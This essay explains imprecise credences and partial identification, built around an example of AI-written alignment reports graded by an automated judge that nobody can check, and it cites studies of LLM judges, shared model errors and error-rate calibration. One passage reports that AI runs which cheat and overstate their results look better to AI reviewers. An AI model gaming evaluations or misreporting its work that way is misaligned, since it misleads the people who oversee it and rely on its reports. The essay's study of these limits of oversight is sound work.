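# Imprecise credences for quantities that no labelled check can verify

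## What is an imprecise credence, and what makes a quantity uncheckable?

An imprecise credence is a degree of belief that no single number describes. The term comes from Bayesian epistemology, which studies degrees of belief and uses probability theory to work out which ones are consistent with each other. Classical Bayesians hold that a rational agent has one exact probability for every proposition they can consider. Their critics reply that thin evidence sometimes supports only a range of probabilities, or more exactly a set of differing probability functions. Statisticians, economists and engineers also work with such sets. The dispute takes an unusual form when nobody can ever compare estimates of a quantity with its true value, because no later observation will show whose estimate was closer.

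### One probability function

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, usually a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Some credences are easy to calculate. In *Imprecise Probabilities*, Mahtani gives the example of a shuffled pack of 52 cards. Six of them are red picture cards, so an agent's credence that the top card is one of these should be 6/52, or 3/26. Mahtani's next example is the proposition that it will snow in London on New Year's Day 2026. No similar calculation is available for this proposition, but the classical Bayesian still expects an exact number.

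A probability function supplies all of an agent's numbers at once. It gives each proposition a value between 0 and 1 and gives 1 to anything that must be true. It also adds up: if two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their separate probabilities. The function an agent holds before a piece of evidence comes in is the agent's prior. Bayesians then model learning as conditionalization. An agent who learns E, and nothing more, should move to

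p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E),

where both quantities on the right come from the prior. Suppose, as Mahtani does, that an agent about to run an experiment has credence 0.2 that the result will be E, and credence 0.5 in some hypothesis H. Suppose also that the prior gives 0.18 to H and E together. If E turns up, the agent's credence in H should rise to 0.18/0.2, which is 0.9. So the prior settles in advance how the agent will respond to each possible result.

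Credences guide choices through expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays $90 with probability 1/3, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $30.

### A set of probability functions

Defenders of imprecise credences represent an agent's beliefs with a set of probability functions, called a credal set, instead of a single function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a full and exact set of opinions. The lower probability of a proposition is the smallest value any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest (strictly, the infimum and supremum, since a range may approach an end point without reaching it). An agent has an imprecise credence in a proposition when the members give it different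 probabilities. According to Mahtani, whatever is true of every member is true of the agent. Where the members conflict, some questions about what the agent believes have no answer.

For example, a 1961 paper by the economist Daniel Ellsberg describes an urn of 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one marble at random. Every member of the credal set assigns red a probability of exactly 1/3, but the probability of blue can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and yellow gets the rest. The table lists three of the infinitely many members.

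| Member | Red | Blue | Yellow | Red, after learning "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blue marbles | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Equal numbers of blue and yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| No yellow marbles | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

This agent believes that red is half as likely as not-red, because all the members agree on it. There is no fact about whether the agent thinks blue is more likely than red. The upper probability of an event and the lower probability of its negation sum to 1, so if the upper probability of blue is 2/3, the lower probability of not-blue is 1/3.

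The last column of the table shows how a credal set changes with evidence. Each member conditionalizes separately, and the results form the new set. Members that gave the evidence zero probability drop out. For example, the member in the middle row gives "not yellow" a probability of 2/3 and red a probability of 1/3, so after learning "not yellow" its probability for red is 1/2. Across the whole set, the probability of red is exactly 1/3 before the evidence and ranges from 1/3 to 1 after it.

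The credence of 1/3 in red does not determine that range, which depends on how each member of the set divides the remaining probability between blue and yellow. The separate intervals for blue and yellow, each from 0 to 2/3, also omit the fact that the two probabilities sum to 2/3 in every member. Because of this, a ticket that pays $90 if either colour is drawn has an expected value of exactly $60 under every member.

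Even a complete list of intervals, one for every proposition, would not repair the loss, because different credal sets can share all their lower and upper probabilities. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, imagines a football match that the home team may win, draw or lose. A fan judges that a win is no more likely than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. The probability functions that respect these judgements give a win between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3. The set of all functions that fit those intervals is wider, and includes some that make a draw likelier than a win, such as 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss. The two sets evaluate some bets differently. A bet that pays 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw has a lowest expected value of 0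 under the fan's set and −1/6 under the wider one. The sets also differ after learning. If the fan hears that the team did not lose, the lower probability of a win becomes 1/2 in the fan's set and 2/5 in the wider one. The belief is therefore the whole set, and the intervals are a summary that is good enough for some purposes.

### What a range might mean

A range of probabilities can describe different states of mind. In one, the agent has an exact credence but cannot find out what it is. The literature usually credits this picture to I. J. Good, who described belief as a black box with a precise probability function inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* casts doubt on whether Good meant this literally, since in some passages he treats the hidden function as a convenience for calculation. On the literal reading, the range contains the candidates for the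 agent's exact credence, and one of them is correct.

The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected that account, arguing in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985) that the belief itself may be indeterminate. An agent can know its own beliefs perfectly well and still find several probability functions, all of them permissible for calculating expected values. Better introspection would not help, because there is no further fact to discover. Levi thinks this is often a reasonable state to be in, and that it can come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence does not warrant a definite number. Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* quotes a defender of imprecise credences who similarly calls them the proper response to unspecific evidence, although the paper goes on to attack that view.

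The two accounts judge the choices people make in Ellsberg's urn problem differently. Offered a prize on red or the same prize on blue, many people choose red. Offered a prize on not-blue or the same prize on not-red, many of the same people choose not-red. No single probability function makes both choices best, since the first requires red to be likelier than blue and the second requires the reverse. If these people have exact credences that they cannot fully identify, at least one of their choices is a mistake. Levi's account permits both, because for each choice there is a permissible function that favours it. This is far from proof that rational beliefs are ever indeterminate. Some experiments find the pattern less common than its reputation suggests, and people with exact credences might choose this way if they suspect that whoever offers the bet can manipulate the odds.

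A range may also be an incomplete description of someone's betting dispositions. The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book gave the field much of its present form, built the theory on prices. On this approach, the lower probability of X is the most an agent would pay for a ticket worth 1 if X is true, and the upper probability is the least the agent would accept for selling one. An agent facing the urn might pay nothing for a ticket on blue, refuse to sell one for less than 2/3, and decline to trade in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* explains that earlier theory ruled out this gap because Bruno de Finetti assumed that anyone unwilling to buy at a price must be happy to sell at it, which forces a single fair price. Walley dropped the assumption and also allowed that a model may include only some of the agent's dispositions. That kind of incompleteness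 can accompany either of the others, since a person whose prices are only partly listed may have an exact credence or an indeterminate one.

Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, divides the causes of imprecision into indeterminacy and incompleteness. Indeterminacy comes from missing information, or from conflicting beliefs or information. Incompleteness comes from weak introspection, the lack of a method for assessing probabilities, or limits on computation. More careful questioning might resolve incompleteness, but it cannot supply missing information. Levi and Walley both focus chiefly on indeterminate belief, which is also what matters for a quantity nobody can check. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, reserves "imprecise" for exact credences that an agent cannot pin down, while most of the field, following Walley, uses it for any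 belief that takes a set of functions to represent. The wider usage is more convenient here.

### Late labels, costly labels and no labels

A label is an observation that reveals the true value of a quantity in a particular case. Many quantities have late labels, which arrive only after the forecast is made. Mahtani's snow forecast, for example, had no label when Mahtani wrote about it but got one on 1 January 2026. Anyone who had written down a credence beforehand could then compare it with the weather. After enough forecasts of this kind, a forecaster can check whether the things given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

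Other labels are available at any time to someone willing to pay for them. *D3-Gym* (2026) describes a collection of data-analysis tasks for AI systems, in which a language model judges the outputs. To test this judge, one of the researchers checked 52 outputs by hand. The judge agreed with the human on 48. It never approved an output that the human had rejected, and it approved 87% of those the human had accepted. The sample is small and the labels rely on one annotator's judgment, but anyone who wanted more certainty could hire more annotators.

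An uncheckable quantity is one for which nobody can obtain a label, however much they spend. The soundness of some kinds of research may be an example. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses the plan to have AI systems do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. Much of that work consists of what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A lack of clear criteria would not be enough to make a task uncheckable. Nobody can write out exact criteria for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people recognise buses reliably, so their verdicts can serve as labels. People are much less reliable about what a set of safety experiments implies for a more capable system. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that the field's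 results at a given moment could be mostly correct or mostly incorrect, and nobody could tell which.

Whether a label counts as late or absent depends partly on when somebody has to act, because a label that arrives after a decision cannot inform it. One could object that science usually finds its mistakes in the end, so these labels are late rather than absent. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for physics, where hypotheses are easy to test. They doubt that it helps with alignment, because an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone catches the error.

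### The graded reports

Suppose an AI system writes research reports and nobody, not even an expert, can grade them for soundness. An automated grader reads them all and approves 80%. What share of the reports is sound?

The grader's approvals are observations, but they are not labels, since approval does not show whether a report is sound. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers typically validate an AI judge by measuring its agreement with human judgements. That method is impossible here because no human judgement of these reports is good enough to serve as the standard. Adding a second automated grader would not solve the problem, because agreement between AI judges cannot establish that they are right. AI judges can do well where the standard is fairly objective. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five language models with three human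 raters on the same set of cultural questions. On task quality, agreement between models and humans reached 88% of the level that the humans reached among themselves, but on two more subjective scales it reached only 58% and 66%.

There is also some reason to fear that graders' approval is an unreliable sign of soundness in this setting. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that an AI reviewer's opinion of a piece of work can be a poor guide to real progress on difficult tasks, partly because runs that cheat and overstate their results accomplish less but look better. This evidence is mostly one researcher's experience with two models that newer ones have since surpassed, so it does not show how often graders fail today, but it makes it hard to assume that they rarely do.

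We could calculate the share of sound reports from the approval rate if we knew how often the grader approves a sound report and how often it approves an unsound one. *D3-Gym* could estimate both because a human had labelled 52 outputs. Nobody can estimate either for the graded reports, so the 80% approval rate is compatible with a wide range of shares.

The share is a single definite number, whatever anybody believes about it. A researcher with precise credences has one probability function over the possible shares and can calculate an expected share from it, perhaps near 80% if the researcher trusts the grader. A researcher with imprecise credences has a set of such functions, some of which treat the grader's approval as strong evidence and others as almost none. Neither researcher will ever see a label that favours one of these functions over another. Asking the system for another ten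 thousand reports would not provide one, because the grader would mark those too.

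## Why can more data leave an unlabelled quantity undetermined?

Bayes' rule shows why another ten thousand graded reports would not settle how many of them are sound.

### Why the odds can stay at the prior odds

Take two hypotheses, A and B, and write out conditionalization for each. Dividing one equation by the other cancels p(E) and leaves

p(A | E) / p(B | E) = [p(A) / p(B)] × [p(E | A) / p(E | B)].

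The odds after the evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under A divided by its probability under B. Evidence that is twice as probable under A as under B doubles the odds on A, while evidence that is equally probable under both leaves the odds unchanged.

Now consider two explanations of the 80% approval rate. On the strict-grader hypothesis, 87.5% of the reports are sound, and the grader approves 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. On the lenient-grader hypothesis, only 75% are sound, and the grader approves 90% of the sound ones and half of the unsound ones. The expected approval rates are

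strict: 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.80
lenient: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80.

If the reports are independent, any particular run of n reports with k approvals has probability 0.8^k × 0.2^(n−k) under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for every possible run. A researcher who starts at three to one in favour of the strict grader will still be at three to one after ten million reports, and a colleague who starts at one to three will still be at one to three.

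Most scientific hypotheses, by contrast, can be distinguished from their rivals with more data. Suppose the rival to the strict-grader hypothesis had been that the grader is equally strict but only 75% of the reports are sound. The expected approval rate would then be 70%. A hundred reports with 80 approvals would multiply the odds against this rival by about 13, and a thousand with 800 approvals would multiply them by about 150 billion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states that, as evidence accumulates, the probabilities of false hypotheses will very probably approach 0. Bayesians can cite this result when critics complain that priors are arbitrary, because enough evidence will wash out the prior. But the result depends on evidence that is more probable under some hypotheses than others. Where the likelihood is flat, meaning that all the hypotheses in some region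 give the data the same probability, the prior is never washed out. Reward functions that fit all possible feedback equally well raise the same difficulty.

### What an approval rate of 80% allows

The strict and lenient graders are only two of many possibilities. Let s be the true-approval rate, the proportion of sound reports that the grader approves, and let f be the false-approval rate, the proportion of unsound reports that it approves. If θ is the sound share, the overall approval rate is θs + (1 − θ)f. Setting this equal to 0.80 and solving for θ gives

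θ = (0.80 − f) / (s − f).

Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. Neither error rate is known, but even if s were known to be 0.9, the estimated sound share would still depend on f.

| False-approval rate f | Sound share θ, if s = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.889 |
| 0.1 | 0.875 |
| 0.3 | 0.833 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 |
| 0.7 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0 |

If f can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, the share can be anywhere from 0 to 0.889. Narrowing f to between 0.1 and 0.5 narrows the share to between 0.75 and 0.875. Most of the fall in the share happens at the lenient end, at high values of f. The share drops by only 0.139 as f rises from 0 to 0.5, then by 0.75 as f rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

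Each of these intervals is an identified set, meaning all the values of a quantity that are compatible with unlimited data and the stated assumptions. More reports would make the estimate of the 0.80, and so of the interval's ends, more precise, but they would not shrink the interval to a point. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of models, the posterior (the probability function after conditionalizing) converges on the true identified set. According to *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012), the shape of the posterior within that set depends on the prior even in the limit of infinite data.

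Without the assumption that s is 0.9, even these bounds disappear. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) study language models that give yes-or-no verdicts on items whose true classification is hidden, and allow the models' errors to depend on one another in any way. They prove that the identified set for the share of items that are truly positive is then the whole range from 0 to 1. This is because a grader that approves 80% of sound reports and 80% of unsound ones will approve 80% overall, whatever share of the reports is sound. Assuming that the grader approves sound reports at least as often as unsound ones does not help, because equal rates satisfy that condition.

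This limits what confidence intervals can tell us. Suppose a statistical method always reports an interval, and that interval contains the true share at least 95% of the time, whatever the truth is. Chen and colleagues show that the method must report the useless interval from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

### Borrowing error rates from reports that experts can check

The most obvious way to justify confining f to the range from 0.1 to 0.5 is calibration. Some reports may be simple enough for experts to grade, so the researcher could measure the grader's error rates on those and assume that the same rates apply to the rest.

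Chen and colleagues work out how much this would help. Suppose calibration shows that a grader approves at least a proportion a of sound reports and rejects at least a proportion b of unsound ones. If w is the overall approval rate, the sound share must lie between (w + b − 1)/b and w/a, cut off at 0 and 1. With w = 0.80, a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the range is 0.6 to 0.889. This is wider than the 0.75 to 0.875 above, partly because calibration gives only minimum levels of accuracy. A grader that approved every sound report and half of the unsound ones would meet both minimums, and its approval rate of 0.80 would imply a sound share of 0.6.

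Another test of the method used 1,000 texts that experts had classified as toxic or non-toxic, 65% of them toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the texts. It caught 79.5% of the toxic ones and correctly passed 87.1% of the others. Treated as minimum accuracies, these rates put the toxic share between 0.497 and 0.707. Claude-2 caught only 34.5% of the toxic texts, and its bounds were 0.156 and 0.789. GPT-4 Turbo's bounds fell between those of the other two models, so combining all three gave no narrower a range than GPT-4 alone. Allowing for sampling error in the accuracy figures widened the combined range to 0.468–0.744.

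The form of the records also made a difference. Chen and colleagues distinguish three designs: one model answering the same question repeatedly, several named models answering once each, and several named models answering repeatedly. For one model, the number of positive answers may be all that is worth keeping. With several models, it matters which model gave which answer. Removing the names from the toxicity data and keeping only the number of flags per text widened the range to 0.348–0.731. But good records help only once calibration has supplied some error rates. All the ranges contain the true value of 0.65, and all depend on accuracy figures from the experts' labels.

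For the graded reports, those figures would have to come from different reports, and the grader may do worse on the ones that matter. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the resulting error exactly. Write s₀ and f₀ for the rates on the calibration cases, and s and f for the rates on the cases of interest. In the limit of unlimited data, the corrected estimate misses the true share θ by

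[θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(f − f₀)] / (s₀ − f₀).

Suppose the grader passes 90% of sound reports, whether easy or hard, but passes 10% of unsound easy reports and 50% of unsound hard ones. If 75% of the hard reports are sound, a researcher who applies the easy-report rates to them would report 87.5% with great confidence. That estimate is too high by 0.25 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points.

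Some evidence suggests that AI judges do change in this way. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges that had to decide whether web-browsing agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised between 84% and 88% of the successes on the shortest records of an agent's actions, but only between 18% and 48% on the longest. Length may not be the cause, but error rates from the short records would clearly be wrong for the long ones. Ameur and colleagues also ran a simulation with four agents, in which they gave the correction perfectly accurate calibration rates. Its estimates were still wrong by as much as 0.245, and it never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. Having people label a random sample of each agent's work cut the largest average error to below 0.003. That remedy requires people to be able to label any case that is randomly selected, so it is not available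 for an uncheckable quantity.

Calibration might cover only some kinds of report. Ameur and colleagues show that, if nothing else is known about the kinds left out, the identified set can be as wide as their share of the total, but no wider. In one example, calibration missed a fifth of the cases and the set ran from 0.445 to 0.645. It contained the true value, 0.525, but not 0.431, the estimate extrapolated from short records. If nobody can check any report of the relevant kind, calibration misses them all and the set runs from 0 to 1.

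Courts and banks have a similar problem, because they see whether someone offends on bail or repays a loan only if they granted the bail or the loan. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, examine what can be learned from such records about the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness. If the missing outcomes could be anything, the records leave a set of possible answers. That set narrows to a single answer if two assumptions hold: among people with the same recorded attributes, those with a visible outcome are no different from those without, and everyone had some chance of a visible outcome. For the reports, the first assumption would mean that checkable and uncheckable reports with the same recorded features mislead the grader equally often. That seems doubtful, since whatever makes a report hard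 for experts to check may well make it hard for the grader too. The second assumption fails because an uncheckable report has no chance of being labelled.

The calibration labels may be faulty. If human graders make mistakes, comparing the automated grader with them measures its agreement with people, not its accuracy, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains. One can correct for this with the humans' own error rates, but only if those are known. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation*, considers reference scores that may share an error with the AI judges they are meant to test. Sunkavalli estimates the overlap by assuming that a single common factor produces it, and concedes that this assumption is untestable.

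A Bayesian might respond by putting a probability on the claim that the error rates carry over, which is coherent. But *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) notes that the probability of a model converges on the truth only if data could refute the model. An approval rate of 80% is compatible with both the claim and its denial, so the prior probability still matters however many reports arrive.

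### Several graders with independent errors

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without any labels, using only the pattern of answers. The method comes from medicine, where several clinicians may record different answers about the same patient and nobody knows the right one. The standard version assumes that the observers' errors are independent given the truth. If the observers are graders approving reports, this means that among the sound reports, one grader's approval gives no information about whether another grader approved, and the same holds among the unsound ones.

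Three graders are needed to get as many free frequencies as unknowns. Three graders can produce eight patterns of approval and rejection, and the frequencies of these patterns sum to 1, so seven are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: the sound share, and a true-approval rate and a false-approval rate for each grader. Two graders give only three free frequencies for five unknowns.

If errors are independent given the truth, any tendency of the graders to approve the same reports must come from the soundness of the reports. Let J be a grader's true-approval rate minus its false-approval rate. Ameur and colleagues give the covariance of two graders' verdicts, a measure of how far they go together, as θ(1 − θ)J₁J₂. The corresponding measure for three graders, the third central moment, is θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃. Squaring the third moment and dividing by the product of the three covariances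 makes every J cancel, which leaves

(1 − 2θ)² / [θ(1 − θ)].

Every quantity needed to calculate this number is observable, so the researcher can solve for θ. The equation has two solutions, which differ only in that sound and unsound are swapped. The researcher can choose between them by assuming only that one of the graders approves sound reports more often than unsound ones.

This lets the data distinguish the strict hypothesis from the lenient one. Each grader approves 80% of the reports under either hypothesis, but three independent strict graders would all approve 63.8% of them, while three independent lenient graders would all approve 57.8%. The likelihood is therefore no longer flat, and a few thousand reports would be enough to tell the two hypotheses apart.

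Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, build on this approach and weaken its main assumption. They require errors to be independent only among items that share the same truth and the same observed features, such as length, difficulty or writing style. Graders may therefore all make more errors on long texts, as long as the analysis accounts for length. They tested the method in a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, where the assumption held by construction. They used three imperfect labels to estimate the difference in tone between Facebook and television advertisements. Their 95% intervals contained the true answer 94.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for intervals from a simple majority vote of the same labels.

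They then tested the method on 1,412 real online complaints from China, estimating how an accusation of official wrongdoing affects whether a complaint is reported upwards. Three language models had labelled the complaints. Treating a single model's labels as correct gave an estimated effect between −1.869 and −0.388, depending on the model. The experts' labels gave −1.039, and the new method gave −0.844, with an interval that included the experts' figure. Over repeated resampling, the method's nominal 95% intervals included the experts' figure 86.2% of the time, compared with 57.2% at best for a single model. That is still below the 95% expected in theory when the assumption is true, and the shortfall could be detected only because experts had labelled every complaint.

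### Shared errors

Suppose that 75% of the reports are sound, and that half of the unsound ones are presented so well that every grader treats them exactly like sound reports. The graders approve 90% of the reports that look sound and 10% of the rest, independently of one another. Each grader then approves half of the unsound reports, as on the lenient hypothesis. But 87.5% of the reports look sound, so every pattern of verdicts is exactly as frequent as it would be if 87.5% were sound and three strict graders judged them independently. For example, all three graders approve 63.8% of the reports in both cases. Dawid and Skene's method will therefore give 87.5% as the share of reports that are sound, although this is the share that look sound.

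The likelihood is flat again, and adding graders that are misled by the same reports will not change that. With four graders, the data have fifteen free frequencies and the independent model has only nine unknowns, which leaves six restrictions to test. The data in this example would pass those tests because they fit the independent model perfectly. Egami and Shin warn that passing such a test does not establish independence. They recommend choosing models from different families and, where independence is in serious doubt, collecting some expert labels.

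Ameur and colleagues suggest setting a limit on how far shared errors could distort the observed moments and reporting every share consistent with that limit. In their example, the true share is 0.525, and assuming independence gives 0.502. A limit matched to the dependence in the simulation gives a range of 0.413 to 0.597, and a limit half that size gives 0.457 to 0.547. The limit has to be chosen on other grounds because the three judges' verdicts cannot be used to determine which one is right.

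One kind of shared error can be detected without labels. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave language models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on how often the two models share an error. The upper bound is the rate at which they accept a claim in common, since every claim they both accept might be false. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no better bounds are possible without labels or further assumptions.

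Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of these, they also accept the true claim, so the contradiction reveals the error. In the other four, they reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and agree with each other, just as they would if both models were right.

The study compared 15 open-weight models on five datasets, four of which had suitable pairs. On three of those four, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false. From the contradictions alone, the researchers could certify only 2% to 11% as false, and the upper bound was too high to be much use. On a set of film reviews, they also used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate a ceiling on shared error, but the actual rate exceeded it for 51 of 78 model pairs.

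Choosing models from different families helped only a little. When the researchers used one type of simple classifier to judge claims from the models' internal activations, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier that share did not fall at all. The claims were fairly simple and had known answers, so the figures may not transfer to research reports, but they make independent errors a poor default assumption.

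### Sets of values and sets of probability functions

An identified set and a credal set can both appear as an interval, so they are easy to confuse. An identified set contains possible values of the quantity. If s is 0.9 and f is between 0.1 and 0.5, then 0.8 is in the identified set because 80% of the reports might be sound. A credal set contains probability functions over such values.

A researcher can accept the identified set from 0.75 to 0.875 and still have precise credences. One might think 0.75 and 0.875 equally likely and rule out everything else, which gives an expected share of 0.8125. Another might spread credence evenly over the range, although an even spread over f differs from an even spread over the share. Both can conditionalize forever without contradiction, but how they divide their credence within the flat region will not change.

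A researcher can also turn the identified set into a credal set, using a method that the economists Giacomini and Kitagawa proposed in 2021 and that *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes. The researcher adopts a single prior for what the data can reveal, here the approval rate. Each possible approval rate has an identified set of shares, and the researcher combines the prior with every possible distribution over those sets. The members of the resulting large credal set have the same distribution over approval rates but differ on soundness. As data accumulate, the range of expected values converges on the smallest interval that contains the identified set, according to *SVARs with breaks* (2024). For the graded reports, the lowest expected share would approach 0.75 and the highest 0.875.

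That is the widest credal set that the assumptions permit, and a researcher might have grounds for a narrower one. Someone who thinks that strict graders are more common than lenient ones could discard the functions that put most of their weight near 0.75, but many would remain. Data can sometimes settle a quantity even when the credal set starts out wide. In Ellsberg's urn, an agent's credence in blue may range from 0 to 2/3 before anyone draws a marble, but repeated draws with replacement would eventually reveal the proportion of blue marbles to any accuracy the agent liked.

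No such draws are available for the graded reports. Suppose two researchers start with the same prior for the approval rate, but one has a precise credence about the sound share and the other adopts the whole of Giacomini and Kitagawa's set. They will make identical forecasts about every approval the grader gives, so the success of those forecasts cannot be a reason to prefer one researcher's state of belief to the other's.

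## If the evidence favours no side, should credence be split evenly?

Forecasts cannot give a reason to prefer either researcher's state of belief, so any such reason has to come from the evidence that both already have. Under the principle of indifference, a long-standing proposal named by John Maynard Keynes, an agent whose evidence favours none of the possibilities should give them all the same probability. For the graded reports, this seems to provide a single prior that every reasonable researcher would share. Meacham (2013) points out in *Impermissive Bayesianism* that if a correct version of the principle picked out exactly one prior, any two agents with the same evidence would have to hold the same credences.

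### White's case for indifference

In *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence*, where "mushy" means imprecise, the philosopher Roger White defends the principle of indifference, which says that evidentially symmetric propositions must receive equal precise credences. White calls two propositions evidentially symmetric for an agent when the agent's evidence supports neither more than the other. Evidence here means everything the agent has to go on, including reasons that do not come from observation. So if an agent knows that exactly one of n possibilities is true, and the evidence about them is symmetric, the agent should give each a credence of 1/n.

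People split their credence evenly in simple cases without thinking about it. In Meacham's example, someone who knows only that a prize is behind one of three doors should intuitively have credence 1/3 that it is behind the first. Someone who knows only that today is Monday or Tuesday should presumably have credence 1/2 in Monday. But Meacham also describes an agent who has just come into existence, with no evidence, and asks how confident this agent should be that there are several thousand chickens nearby. It is hard to believe that rationality requires a credence of 0.7, 0.1 or any other particular number.

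White's argument starts from evidentialism, the view that how confident an agent should be depends only on the agent's evidence. Suppose the evidence supports neither p nor q more than the other. If the agent is more confident of one, nothing in the evidence accounts for the extra confidence, so it is arbitrary. The agent should therefore not be more confident of one than of the other.

A defender of imprecise credences can accept every step of this argument. In Ellsberg's urn, an agent whose credence in blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 is not more confident of blue than of yellow, or of yellow than of blue. The agent does not have equal credences in them either, because some members of the credal set assign blue the higher probability and others assign it to yellow. Novack's *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference* (2010) formulates the principle in a way that allows this. On Novack's version,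 evidential symmetry requires only a belief state that favours neither side, and an agent can satisfy that by suspending judgement. Showing that the credences must be equal takes a further argument.

White has such an argument, based on frequencies. Many philosophers who reject indifference still think that credences should match known frequencies. If an agent knows that Kim is in a class where 30% of the students are left-handed, and has no other evidence about which hand Kim uses, the agent's credence that Kim is left-handed should be 0.3. White shows that this rule, stated generally enough, entails the principle of indifference. If exactly one of n possibilities is true, and the agent's evidence about them is symmetric, the possibilities themselves can be treated as a population in which the proportion of true members is 1/n. The agent knows this proportion, knows that the first possibility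 belongs to the population, and has no evidence that favours it over the others. So the agent's credence in it should be 1/n, and the same is true of each of the others.

A critic could block the proof by restricting the rule about frequencies to populations like the students in the class, who exist whether or not anybody asks about Kim. A list of possibilities would not qualify, because it depends on how somebody chose to divide them up. But the critic then has to explain why knowing that one student in three is left-handed should fix a credence when knowing that one hypothesis in three is true should not.

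A similar dispute concerns chance. David Lewis's Principal Principle is, roughly, that credences should match known objective chances. Hawthorne, Landes, Wallmann and Williamson have argued that it implies the principle of indifference. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) rejects their argument. Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025) also reject it, while working out exactly when an agent's credences are compatible with a set of possible chances. If the critics are right, someone can match credences to known chances without accepting indifference. That would not affect White's proof from frequencies.

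### The mystery square

The standard objection to indifference is that an agent can divide the same possibilities in more than one way. White discusses a mystery square, adapted from an example in the work of Bas van Fraassen. An agent knows that the square is at most two feet wide and knows nothing else about its size. Here are two ways of dividing the possibilities:

| By side | By area |
|---|---|
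| L1: 0 to 1 foot | A1: 0 to 1 square foot |
| L2: 1 to 2 feet | A2: 1 to 2 square feet |
| | A3: 2 to 3 square feet |
| | A4: 3 to 4 square feet |

Nothing the agent knows favours L1 over L2, so indifference gives each 1/2. Nothing it knows favours any of the four areas over the others, so indifference gives each area 1/4. But L1 and A1 describe the same squares, so the agent's credence in a single proposition would have to be both 1/2 and 1/4.

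Most philosophers blame the principle of indifference for this contradiction. White replies that the two judgements of symmetry produce a contradiction on their own, without any assumption about credences. If the evidence is symmetric between the areas, it supports A2 exactly as well as A1, which is equivalent to L1. If it is also symmetric between the lengths, it supports L1 exactly as well as L2, which is equivalent to "A2 or A3 or A4". So the evidence supports A2 exactly as well as "A2 or A3 or A4". That cannot be right while A3 and A4 remain possible, because the second proposition is true whenever the first is, and in other cases too. White concludes that the two symmetry judgements cannot both be true. The principle of indifference applies only where the evidence is symmetric, so the example does not refute it. The same reply also defends the proof from frequencies. One member in two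 is true on the first list and one in four on the second, but the agent's evidence is not symmetric for at least one of the lists.

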